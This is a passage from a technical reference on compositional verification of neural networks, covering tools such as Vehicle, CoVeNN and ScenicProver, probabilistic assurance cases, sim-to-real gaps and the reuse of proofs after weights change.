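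To prevent this, engineers write the specification once, in a language also called Vehicle. They state ψ in physical units and include the conversion in the definition. Vehicle's compiler translates the specification into queries about raw inputs for the network verifier Marabou, and into a statement about physical quantities for the proof assistant. It can also produce a training objective from the same specification. *Vehicle* (2022) describes a version that linked Marabou to one proof assistant, Agda, and was used to verify a crosswind controller with over 20,000 nodes. By 2026 the language also supported Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra, and Daggitt and colleagues had proved the crosswind result in all four.

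All four accept ψ(N) without checking its proof, either as an axiom or, in Isabelle, as an explicit assumption of the theorems. Relying on the final result therefore means trusting both Marabou and Vehicle's compiler. Daggitt and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable for now, because a trained network may have millions of weights, and earlier attempts to represent networks inside proof assistants had trouble with much smaller ones. They hope that network verifiers will eventually produce proofs that a proof assistant can check.

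When Marabou verifies a network, Vehicle can store the result with the network file's location and a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Vehicle can later use the hash to detect that someone has replaced or retrained the network. Only the Agda and Rocq versions have this feature.

### A device that chooses drug doses

The second example in the same paper is a simulated medical device that gives repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit, even between doses, so the proof has to cover continuous time.

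After a dose, the concentration rises to a peak and then decays. The condition ψ is that the current concentration, plus the peak that the new dose would produce on its own, is within the limit. Daggitt and colleagues also assume that doses are far enough apart that each passes its peak before the next is given. The concentration from earlier doses can then only fall, so the total never exceeds the sum that ψ limits. Induction extends this result to any number of doses. The peak's height depends on exponentials that may have no exact decimal value, so Vehicle uses upper and lower bounds for them, and a proof in Rocq shows that the bounds are correct. The whole Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long.

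However, the verified condition is slightly weaker than the one the theorem requires. Marabou has limitations with strict inequalities, so the researchers adapted the specification. In the file generated for Rocq, if the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the verified condition is only that the dose is below 0.001. On its own, this would allow an overshoot of about 0.00004 on a limit of 30, which is medically trivial.

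In both examples, people had to find ψ themselves. Ivanov and colleagues had already objected that it is difficult in general to reduce a whole system's safety to a condition on the network's inputs and outputs. They consider this essentially the same problem as finding a loop invariant for a program. Finding the condition is manageable when the inputs are two positions or five medical measurements. When the input is a camera image, the condition would have to be about pixels, so Păsăreanu and colleagues' assumption mentions only the network's outputs.

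### Teams of learning agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. When several agents learn together, each agent's environment includes the others, whose behaviour keeps changing, so an assumption about them may become false during training.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) addresses this with shields, programs that block any action that could break a safety rule. In the paper's simplest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. If each agent's shield has to ensure safety whatever the other agent does, both shields must block 1. This prevents the first agent from choosing 1 while the second chooses 0, even if that is the best outcome. But if the second agent's shield always enforces 0,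 the first agent's shield can safely permit 1.

These obligations can depend on each other in a circle, so a program has to certify them together before learning starts. It searches for a set of states that the system can never leave as long as every agent takes an action that its shield permits. The agents can then learn and act separately, and the safety rule holds during and after training. In three of the six test environments, no set of shields could enforce the chosen rule without such obligations. The guarantee depends on a finite model of the environment that represents every outcome relevant to safety.

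In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) instead use contracts to divide a task. Each contract specifies a subtask, a time limit and a required probability of success. In one task, a chess knight and rook press plates to open gates so that a king can reach a throne. Any agent that can fulfil a contract may take it over without changes to the other agents. On three benchmarks, with five training runs each, the teams succeeded in 100% of the final evaluations. In a smaller timing test, comparable methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train.

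The 100% success rate was observed, not proved. The method also assumes that agents outside the current subtask can stay idle without interfering with those working on it, much as Rushby's approach to aircraft software requires partitioning.

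## Can a neural network itself be verified piece by piece?

The methods described so far either analyse a network as a whole or leave it out of the proof. But a network is a sequence of layers, so one can cut it into shorter networks and prove something about each. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a program that does this automatically, mainly to save memory.

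### Why verifiers run out of memory

Most leading network verifiers use bound propagation. They start with a range for each input, calculate a range certain to contain each unit's value in the first layer, and continue layer by layer to the output. The simplest version keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each unit, and these ranges together form a box.

Boxes take little computation, but they ignore how the units' values depend on each other. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One unit computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes x₁ − x₂, so both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds them. The true sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but the box gives a range from −4 to 4 because it allows both units to equal 2 at once,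 which would require x₂ to be both 1 and −1.

More precise methods keep these connections by expressing each bound in terms of the original inputs, but they have to store large tables of coefficients. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases, for instance by whether a particular ReLU unit outputs zero, and often analyses thousands of cases at once. All of this normally has to fit in the memory of one graphics processor (GPU).

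Duong and colleagues measured how large a network can get before verifiers run out of memory on a GPU with 24 gigabytes. They trained image classifiers called residual networks (ResNets), which consist of repeated blocks of layers, and tested two leading verifiers on them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Both finished on networks with up to nine blocks, and both ran out of memory on every problem with twelve or more blocks. Using the computer's main memory instead didn't help, because either the operating system stopped the verifiers or a single pass through the network took more than 30 minutes.

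### How CoVeNN works

CoVeNN relies on an existing verifier to do the proofs, and proceeds as follows:

1. **Cut the network.** CoVeNN divides it into consecutive pieces. It prefers cuts between layers, at points where few numbers pass from one piece to the next. It also prefers late cuts and the largest pieces that the verifier can handle.
2. **Bound each piece.** The verifier calculates a box for the first piece's outputs. This box becomes the assumption for the second piece, and so on.
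3. **Check the requirement.** If the last box is tight enough to prove the required property, CoVeNN stops.
4. **Guess tighter boxes.** Otherwise, CoVeNN searches for inputs that push a piece's outputs as low and as high as possible. The range it finds is usually too narrow, because the search can miss extreme cases, while the proved box is usually too wide. CoVeNN chooses a box in between.
5. **Prove or loosen the guess.** The verifier tries to prove that the outputs stay inside the new box. If it can't, CoVeNN widens the box to the best bounds that the verifier did prove.
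6. **Try the last piece again.** CoVeNN repeats steps 4 to 6 until it succeeds, up to a limit on rounds or time.

Every box that CoVeNN passes along has a proof, so the non-circular rule for a chain of components applies. It returns either "proved" or "unknown", and never shows that a property is false.

### A worked example

In the paper's example, input x₁ is between −2 and 2, and input x₂ is between −1 and 1. Output y₁ must always be greater than output y₂. CoVeNN cuts the network into two halves, and the first passes two numbers, n₁ and n₂, to the second.

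The verifier's first pass shows that n₁ lies within ±5 and n₂ within ±10. That box is too wide to prove the requirement for the second half. The search for extreme values reaches only ±2 for n₁ and ±4 for n₂. CoVeNN then guesses a box halfway between the two:

- for n₁, 2 + ½ × (5 − 2) = 3.5
- for n₂, 4 + ½ × (10 − 4) = 7

The submitted version of the paper and Duong and colleagues' conference slides give ±3 and ±5 here. The two values don't come from the same fraction, because 3 is a third of the way from 2 to 5, while 5 is a sixth of the way from 4 to 10.

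The verifier now tries to prove that n₁ ≥ −3.5. Suppose it can prove only that n₁ − (−3.5) ≥ −0.5. The attempt fails, but rearranging the inequality gives n₁ ≥ −4, a proved bound tighter than −5. The same happens at the upper end, giving n₁ ≤ 4. If the verifier also confirms the existing bounds of ±7 for n₂, the result is the paper's final box, with n₁ between −4 and 4 and n₂ between −7 and 7. The second half of the network satisfies the requirement for every pair of numbers in this box, which completes the proof.

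| Box for n₁ and n₂ | Does the first half stay inside it? | Does the second half ensure y₁ > y₂? |
|---|---|---|
| ±5, ±10 | Proved | Not proved |
| ±2, ±4 | No | Yes |
| ±3.5, ±7 | Not proved | Yes |
| ±4, ±7 | Proved | Proved |

The two "Yes" entries follow from the last row, because those boxes lie inside the final one.

### What the evaluation found

Duong and colleagues tested seven networks, with 20 properties each. Four were ResNets, and each of their properties required that no change below a given size to a particular image alter its class. The other three were variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image and then reconstruct it. Their properties required the reconstruction to stay close to the original image despite small changes to the input. The table shows how many of the 20 properties each tool proved. CoVeNN used NeuralSAT as its verifier.

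| Network | Layers | Parameters | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | CoVeNN | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, basic | 20 | 10,000 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 1–2 |
| VAE, wide | 20 | 39,000 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| VAE, deep | 28 | 15,000 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 20 | 113,000 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| ResNet, 12 blocks | 38 | 230,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| ResNet, 18 blocks | 56 | 348,000 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 2 |
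| ResNet, 36 blocks | 110 | 706,000 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 3 |
| Total | | | 11 | 14 | 95 | |

CoVeNN therefore proved nearly seven times as many properties as the better of the two verifiers. The gain comes from cutting up networks that are too large to fit into memory whole. CoVeNN didn't cut the smallest ResNet, which does fit, and proved no more properties on it than NeuralSAT alone. The factor of seven also depends on the choice of networks, since Duong and colleagues looked for problems that existing tools couldn't solve.

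Without the refinement in steps 4 to 6, CoVeNN proved 45 properties. Refinement made no difference on the ResNets with 12 and 36 blocks, where cutting the network was enough. It raised the number of proofs from 9 to 18 on the ResNet with 18 blocks, and from 3 to 44 in total on the three VAEs.

Refinement takes time, however. CoVeNN reached the one-hour limit per problem in 15 of 20 cases on the deep VAE. In each round, it tightens only the outputs with the widest ranges. It completed 83 proofs when tightening 64 outputs per round and 95 when tightening 128, but only 91 or 92 when tightening 256, because the extra work used up the hour.

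The tools together left 42 of the 140 properties unsettled, and nobody found a counterexample to any of them, so some may well be true. A true property can remain unproved even if CoVeNN finds the tightest possible boxes. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's example, suppose the cut falls just before the two units are added. The tightest box lets each unit range from −2 to 2, so it allows a sum of 4. The real maximum is 2, so a requirement that the sum stay below 3 is true, but no box at that cut can prove it.

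Splitting one verification problem between several GPUs also makes more memory available. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of doing this with two GPUs. The first divides both the network's weights and the verifier's tables of coefficients. It cut peak memory on one network from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU, but it uses boxes for some intermediate bounds, which changed the final bounds by less than 6 in four-layer networks and by up to 792 in a six-layer one. The second divides only the stored weights. It gives exactly the same bounds as a single GPU, but cut peak memory by only 34% to 39% on wide networks.

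### Are the pieces reusable?

In the worked example, the result about the second half looks like a contract that one could store as a sealed result. It assumes that n₁ is within ±4 and n₂ within ±7, guarantees that y₁ is greater than y₂, and doesn't mention the first half. One could therefore reuse it with any other first half that keeps n₁ and n₂ within the same bounds.

This will seldom happen in practice. Each property in the evaluation concerns small changes to one particular image. A different image produces different values at the cut, so it needs its own boxes. Retraining usually changes the weights in both halves, so neither result applies directly to the new network.

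The verifier and its memory also affect where the network is cut. With a larger GPU, CoVeNN might cut the same network elsewhere or not at all. So its pieces are convenient units of computation, unlike a controller or a sensor, which has a job an engineer can describe. A VAE is a partial exception because it has a natural cut between the part that compresses the image and the part that reconstructs it. But even there, the boxes only give ranges for the numbers at the cut for one small set of inputs, without showing what those numbers mean.

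### When a trained network has meaningful parts

It might still be possible to find parts with separate jobs in a network that nobody designed that way. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, study this for classifiers. They divide a network by class instead of by layer. Each part judges whether an input belongs to one particular class, and the combined classifier picks the class whose part gives the highest score. A decomposition has to meet three conditions:

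- **Agreement near the boundaries.** For inputs close to the boundary between two classes, the combined parts disagree with the original network in at most a fraction ε of cases.
- **Limited overlap.** For any two parts, the number of units they share, divided by the number that at least one of them uses, is at most γ.
- **Smaller parts.** Each part leaves out at least a fraction η of the original network's units.

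The first condition concerns boundaries because two networks can be equally accurate overall and still treat borderline cases differently. The other two conditions rule out trivial solutions, such as using a full copy of the network for every class. In their experiments, Lee and colleagues set ε to 10%, γ to 50% and η to 30%.

The program learns a mask for each class that switches off half of the units and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. To train the masks on borderline cases, it alters an input until the network's predicted class changes. It then repeatedly halves the distance between two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary to produce examples very close to it.

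Measuring the distance to a boundary exactly is impractical, so for the final test they used the 20% of inputs with the smallest gap between the two highest class scores. They tested a small version of the language model BERT on two text-classification tasks, and two vision networks, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. These are the results for text, including a comparison with an existing method called Wanda, which removes the weights that seem least important:

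| Method and task | Disagreement near boundaries | Largest overlap | Meets all conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned masks, DBPedia (14 classes) | 5.2% | 36% | Yes |
| Learned masks, AG News (4 classes) | 21.3% | 40% | No |
| Wanda, individual weights, DBPedia | 1.0% | 99% | No |
| Wanda, whole units, DBPedia | 38.0% | 99% | No |

Removing individual weights with Wanda preserved the network's answers almost perfectly, but only because the 14 parts were nearly identical. Learned masks produced distinct parts in both vision networks, but the answers differed too often from those of the original networks. When Lee and colleagues changed the method to reduce these differences, the parts overlapped more.

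Lee and colleagues conclude that language networks are much easier to decompose than vision networks, perhaps because they store information about each class in more separate places. The evidence for this is thin, since only one of the two language tasks met the conditions and both used the same small model. Even in the task that did, the best part disagreed with the original network on 1.7% of borderline inputs and the worst on 51%. The combined classifier performed well because the other parts' scores compensated for such errors, so some parts weren't reliable on their own.

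In their introduction, Lee and colleagues claim that decomposition makes verification scale better, but their experiments don't test this, and their conclusion leaves it to future work. Each part keeps half of the units, so the 14 parts for DBPedia add up to seven times the size of the original. Verifying them separately would save computation only if the computation needed rises steeply with size. The agreement condition is also statistical, so the original network may behave differently from the combined parts on some inputs that a proof covers. A proof about the combined parts would therefore not carry over to the original, though it could still be useful to someone who deployed the parts instead.

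### How large a network can be verified?

CoVeNN's largest network has 706,000 parameters. The annual competition for network verifiers includes larger ones, but parameter count alone is a poor measure of difficulty. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 sets of problems, on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest network is VGG-16, an image classifier, and some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. Two other sets include networks with over 60 million parameters, but only two inputs can vary in one set and five in the other.

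Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify than simpler designs of the same size. The competition's set for vision transformers therefore used networks with only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. These networks classified only about 60% of images correctly, and the properties allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its full range.

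In 2026, Ladner and colleagues still described neural network verification as an open problem. In that year's verification competition, the largest GPU available had 24 gigabytes of memory, and the time limits for each set of problems could total at most six hours.

Kimi K2, an open-weight language model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 1.4 million times as many as CoVeNN's largest network. At four bytes per parameter, its weights alone would take up 4,000 gigabytes, or about 167 times the memory of the competition's largest GPU. CoVeNN used at most three pieces in its evaluation. A similar tool could in principle load Kimi K2 one piece at a time, but it would need well over a hundred pieces, and every cut discards connections between units.

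Even with unlimited memory, someone would have to specify which inputs a proof about a language model should cover. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a verifier that can only run a model and observe its answers. In the worst case, this verifier would have to try every text up to a given length to prove a property of them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. A proof is practical only if the inputs form a set with a compact description, such as all texts that follow a fixed pattern, and cutting the model into pieces doesn't provide that description.

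## How are proofs, tests and supplier guarantees combined in one argument?

An emergency-braking system may contain software that engineers have proved correct, a perception network that they can only test, and a radar whose accuracy they know from its manufacturer. An assurance case combines this evidence in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers can seldom fully specify or verify a learned component, so most of the evidence for it is statistical. They run the component many times and count its failures.

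### What "probability p, confidence c" means

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) attaches a probability p and a confidence c to a contract that rests on tests. The contract holds with probability at least p if "A implies G" is true in at least a fraction p of all runs from a stated random distribution. Tests can only estimate this fraction, and they may overestimate it if the sample happens to contain too few failures. The confidence c accounts for that risk. If someone repeated the whole series of tests many times, the calculated p would be a correct lower bound in at least a fraction c of the repetitions.

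The calculation is simplest when no run fails. A component that succeeds with probability p passes all n independent runs with probability pⁿ, so the lower bound at confidence level c is the value of p for which pⁿ = 1 − c. At 99.9% confidence, 1,000 runs without a failure give a bound of 99.3%. Raising the bound to 99.99% takes about 69,000 such runs. When some runs fail, Vin and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method that extends this calculation to include failures.

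A test result is weaker than a proof. A proved triple ⟨A, M, G⟩ covers every environment that satisfies A, but a probability p estimated from tests applies only to the distribution that the tests used. If pedestrians wear dark clothes in 1% of test runs and 20% of real encounters, the component may fail more often in use, even if A holds throughout.

Runs that violate the assumption A also count as fulfilling the contract. If A holds in only 1% of runs, a component that breaks its guarantee in all of those runs still fulfils the contract with probability 0.99. A sealed result based on tests therefore has to record the distribution of runs and how often A held in it.

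### Adding up the risks

Suppose two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂. They fail in at most 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂ of runs, and the chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of these. Both therefore hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. If the two sets of tests are independent, both bounds are correct with confidence c₁ × c₂. Repeating the rule for more parts, each with p = 0.99 and c = 0.999, gives:

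| Number of parts | Combined probability | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.905 |

If 100 parts each have a reliability bound of 0.99, the combined argument gives no guarantee for the whole system, because the parts' possible failure probabilities of 0.01 add up to 1. To reach 0.95 for the whole system, each part would need a bound of 0.9995, which takes about 13,800 failure-free runs per part instead of 688.

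Testing a system part by part also takes more runs than testing it whole. Showing that five parts each reach 0.99 takes 3,440 failure-free runs in total, while 104 failure-free runs of the whole system would establish the same combined result. Tests of a part may be cheaper, and developers may be able to reuse them. But the larger gain comes from replacing some tests with proofs, because a proved contract has p = 1 and so doesn't lower the combined result.

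The sum rule doesn't require the parts to fail independently. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses it for agents built on language models, along with a more precise alternative that multiplies the probability that the first layer of safeguards works by the probability that the second works given that the first did, and so on. With 0.99 at every stage, a hundred stages would give 0.37, whereas the sum rule would give zero. But each later probability depends on the parts before it, so changing an earlier part can invalidate the later figures.

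Layers that rely on the same language model may fail together. If the system needs every layer to work, shared failures make the sum rule too cautious, but not wrong. For example, if three layers all fail in the same 1% of runs, the system works in 99% of runs, while the rule gives a lower bound of only 97%. Bensalem and colleagues also give a formula that adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together. In this example it gives 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 = 1, which is above the true value of 0.99, so the formula doesn't give a valid lower bound.

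### How ScenicProver builds an argument

ScenicProver is a tool that does this bookkeeping automatically. It is based on Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes, such as traffic in varying weather. The user describes the environment, the components and their contracts, then supports each basic contract with one of three kinds of evidence:

- **Tests.** ScenicProver draws random scenes, runs them in a simulator, counts the failures and calculates p for the chosen confidence.
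- **Proofs.** The user supplies a proof for the proof assistant Lean to check. If Lean accepts it, p is 1. Otherwise p is 0.
- **Assumptions.** The user states that a contract holds, with a given probability and confidence, perhaps because a manufacturer promises it. ScenicProver accepts this without checking.

The tool then combines the contracts, using Pacti for much of the algebra. Refinement leaves p and c unchanged, because any run that satisfies the stronger contract also satisfies the weaker one. Composition, conjunction and an operation called strong merge all follow the sum rule. Under strong merge, both guarantees apply, but only where both assumptions hold.

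Vin and colleagues add an operation of their own, the weak merge. It joins two contracts for the same component into one that applies when either assumption holds and promises at least one of the two guarantees. This is most useful when the guarantees are the same and the conditions differ, such as sunny and rainy weather. If a fraction q of scenes meets the first assumption, the result is

p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₂,

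where p₁ applies to those scenes and p₂ to all the others. The risks are averaged instead of added, since each scene falls under only one of the two cases. Two contracts at 0.99 give 0.99, where the sum rule would give 0.98.

The version that ScenicProver implements needs a proof of one of the contracts. The tool samples a scene and, if the scene meets the proved contract's assumption, counts it as a pass without simulating it. This leaves more time to simulate the other scenes. The method works only if the tool can check the assumption before the simulation starts, as it can with weather.

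The output is an assurance case written as a text tree. The contract for the whole system is at the top, with its probability and confidence. The contracts that support it are below, and the tree ends in individual proofs, test counts and entries marked "Assumed".

### The emergency-braking study

In the first case study, a car must stay more than 5 metres behind the vehicle in front. It estimates the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and a filter picks the middle one of the three readings. Vin and colleagues assume that the radar is accurate to within 0.1 metres if the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate in good weather. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are within 0.1 metres of the true distance, so the middle reading must be too, whatever the camera's reading. This argument covers 35% of scenes, so the tool simulates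 only the other 65%.

After 480 minutes of testing, the lower bounds at 99.8% confidence were:

| Part | Tests in all conditions | Proof for 35%, tests for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Perception system | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Brakes (assumed) | 99% | 99% |
| Whole car | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row follows from the sum rule: 0.9559 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.9459. Neither the braking software nor the speedometer lowers the total, because the software has a proof and Vin and colleagues assume the speedometer is perfect. The first column's assurance case contains tests of the perception system only, although they describe it as testing the system as a monolith. For the brakes and speedometer, it relies on the same assumptions as the second column.

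The sensors are also heavily simplified. Each one takes the true distance from the simulator and adds an artificial error, so the study doesn't test a network that interprets images. Vin and colleagues leave a larger industrial study to future work.

The raw counts cast doubt on the size of the improvement. Testing in all conditions produced 220 failures in 3,594 valid runs, or 6.1%. The combined method recorded 197 failures in 5,519, or 3.6%, including 1,876 scenes that it counted as passes without simulating them. Both methods drew scenes from the same description, so their failure rates should be about equal if the assumed sensor guarantees were true in the simulator. The difference is far too large to be chance, and it accounts for about 2.5 of the 3 percentage points gained, which leaves only about half a point for more efficient testing. Vin and colleagues don't discuss the difference,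 but one possible explanation is that the simulated sensors sometimes violated their assumed guarantees.

A second study, which they added in November 2026, gives a cleaner comparison. A drone has to fly along a wall in wind without coming too close to the wall or the ground, and without drifting away from either. It estimates its position from satellite signals and from a camera combined with motion sensors. The assumed contracts for these sensors and for the drone's response to commands cover 53% of scenes. Neither method recorded any failures:

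| Method | Scenes simulated | Scenes counted as passes | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in all conditions | 1,752 | 0 | 99.61% |
| Proof for 53%, tests for the rest | 1,738 | 1,980 | 99.81% |

The whole gain here comes from the 1,980 scenes that needed no simulation, and it depends on the assumed contracts holding without exception. If they held in only 99% of the covered scenes, the weak merge formula would give about 99.3%, which is worse than simulating everything.

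Claude Code wrote the Lean proofs for the drone in a few minutes, while the handwritten proofs for the car took significant time. ScenicProver itself generates the theorem statements from the contracts, so an AI prover can't make its task easier by changing the statements.

### How one error can undermine several results

ScenicProver multiplies confidences, which requires all the evidence to be independent. Without independence, one can apply the sum rule to the confidences too, and the combined confidence is only slightly lower. Five results at 0.999 still give a combined confidence of 0.995.

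The main danger is an error that makes the individual results wrong. Suppose a simulator makes pedestrians too easy to see, and engineers use it to test a detector, a tracking program and a braking controller. Each test series gives a lower bound of 99% on how often the part works, with confidence 0.999, so the combined bound for the system is 97% with confidence 0.997. If each part works only 95% of the time on real roads, the system may work as little as 85% of the time. The simulator's error makes all three bounds wrong, even if the engineers drew the test scenes independently.

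More testing doesn't help, because it only measures the component's performance in the faulty simulator more precisely. The figure of 0.999 accounts only for sampling error. If engineers believe there is a 5% chance of such a fault, they can't reasonably be more than 95% confident in any of the bounds, however many tests they run.

A wrong specification from a supplier can do similar damage if several contracts rely on it. The assurance case names the scene description behind each set of tests, so a reader can look for shared sources, but the calculated confidence does not account for them.

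### From the simulator to the road

Vin and colleagues note that their test results are valid only for the simulated system. The earlier *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) shows how much simulation and reality can differ. It used Scenic to describe a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian hesitates in the road. The simulator reproduced a real test track in California in detail, and the car counted as unsafe if its centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's.

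About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The researchers repeated seven cases on the track with a pedestrian dummy, for a total of 23 runs. Of the eight runs based on unsafe cases, five were unsafe, including one collision. Of the 15 based on safe cases, 14 were safe. The exception was a near miss in which the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

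Simulation was therefore good at finding dangerous cases to try on the track, but supporting a guarantee is much harder. Even if the 15 safe cases had been a random sample, 14 successes would support a lower bound of only about 72% on the success rate, at 95% confidence. When the researchers fed the conditions of four track runs back into the simulator, the car's simulated and real paths still differed by roughly 5 to 11 metres or seconds at worst. They concluded that the simulator wasn't accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car from simulation alone.

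One remedy is to measure the simulator's error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this by running a small number of paired tests, each done both in simulation and on a real robot. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of a large number of simulated tests, but its success rate in the paired tests is 5 percentage points lower in reality than in simulation. The corrected estimate is 85%, with a margin of error that reflects the small number of pairs. The method needed 20% to 25% less hardware testing to reach similarly tight bounds, so most of the real tests were still necessary.

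Another approach is to bound the error for each state and command, so that a controller can allow for it. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a neural network to bound the gap between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator, and the guarantee also covers states missing from the data. The simulator must still resemble reality closely. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a bound on the average gap that holds with a stated probability. Anyone using such a bound in an assurance case would have to count the chance that it is wrong along with the argument's other chances of error.

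Even a perfect simulator gives misleading results if it draws the wrong mix of scenes. In the braking study, the perception system's lower bound is only 93.34% in the conditions that the proof doesn't cover, which make up 65% of the simulated scenes. If they made up 90% of real driving, perhaps because the car was sold in a rainy region, the bound for the whole car would fall from 94.59% to about 93.0%.

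### A separate estimate for each situation

Developers can recalculate for a new mix of conditions only if they have kept the results for each condition separate. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose doing this by dividing a component's intended operating conditions into situations, such as "rain, high wind, night", and giving the component a contract for each. Test results and field observations then update the estimate for the situation in which they occurred. Watson, Alur and colleagues similarly divide a task such as car navigation into scenarios in their method for verifying systems with neural perception.

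After r successes and s failures in a situation, the CUBICS estimate with its neutral default settings is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). Its uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2), which starts at 1 and shrinks as data accumulates. When the situation is uncertain, the system divides each observation among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. For example, if one situation has a probability of 80% and another 20%, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in the first and 0.2 in the second.

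Herd and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with eight situations whose failure rates they had chosen. Over 5,000 simulated cycles, the estimates converged on the true rates and stayed less certain for rare situations. They then tested an object detector, YOLOv12, on BDD100K, a collection of annotated driving images. The table shows how many of the people in the images it detected:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
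|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure looks precise, but the rate in fog is much lower. If the 22 observations were independent, so few detections would be very unlikely at a true rate of 65%. But people in the same image share the same fog and light, so the evidence may be weaker than 22 independent observations would provide. CUBICS combined the separate estimates and got the same overall rate of 0.653, but with about 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled figure.

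The estimates for rare situations also depend on the starting assumption. Changing it from pessimistic to optimistic raised the foggy estimate from 0.217 to 0.283, while the estimate for clear days barely changed. Mislabelled conditions also affect estimates for rare situations. When Herd and colleagues relabelled even a small share of the clear-day results as foggy, the foggy estimate rose visibly.

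Dividing conditions more finely makes each situation rarer. Twenty yes-or-no conditions would produce over a million situations, most with little or no data. CUBICS also counts all misses equally, although missing a pedestrian just ahead is more dangerous than missing one far away. The overall estimate leaves out any situation that nobody thought to define.

Herd and colleagues evaluate one component at a time and leave combining several to future work. One difficulty is that CUBICS produces best estimates, while the sum rule needs lower bounds. For example, the test images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS estimates the detection rate at 0.333 because, with so little data, its neutral starting value of 0.5 still strongly affects the result. A lower confidence bound from the same observation would be zero.

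## What survives of a verification result when a network's weights change?

A verification result for a neural network covers only the exact weights that were verified, so strictly speaking it no longer applies once they change. Developers often change weights by fine-tuning a network on new data, pruning it (setting some weights to zero), or quantizing it (storing each weight with fewer bits so that the network runs faster). A full new proof each time can take a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse the old one.

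An engineer can reuse a verification result in two ways after a network's weights change. The first is to keep the old conclusion without checking the new network, which requires a proof that the change could not have made the conclusion false. Without that proof, the conclusion may be false. The second is to check the new network in full and use records from the old proof to do it faster, much as regression verification does for ordinary software. If the records don't help, the only harm is wasted time.

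### A 5% change that breaks a proof

The toy network from the beginning of this reference has two ReLU units and computes

y = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where x₁ is between −1 and 1, x₂ is between 0 and 1, and an output of −0.5 or less is dangerous. Suppose the contract assumes that x₁ is at most 0.24. The first unit then gives at most 0.48, so y is at least −0.48 and the network is safe.

Suppose retraining changes the weight 2 to 2.1. At the input (0.24, 0.5), the first unit gives 0.504 and the second gives 0, so y is −0.504. The property is now false, even though no output in the region has moved by more than 0.024, because the old proof had a margin of only 0.02.

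The same proof shows which changes are harmless. If w replaces the weight 2, the first unit gives at most 0.24w for any w ≥ 0, so the network is safe as long as w is no more than 2.08. The weights inside the second unit can take any values, because the proof uses only one fact about that unit, which is that a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

### Starting from the old search tree

Many verifiers use branch and bound. They calculate a lower bound on a score that is never negative if the property holds. When that bound is too loose, they split the problem into cases by whether a ReLU unit outputs zero. The splits form a tree whose leaves are the cases the verifier proved.

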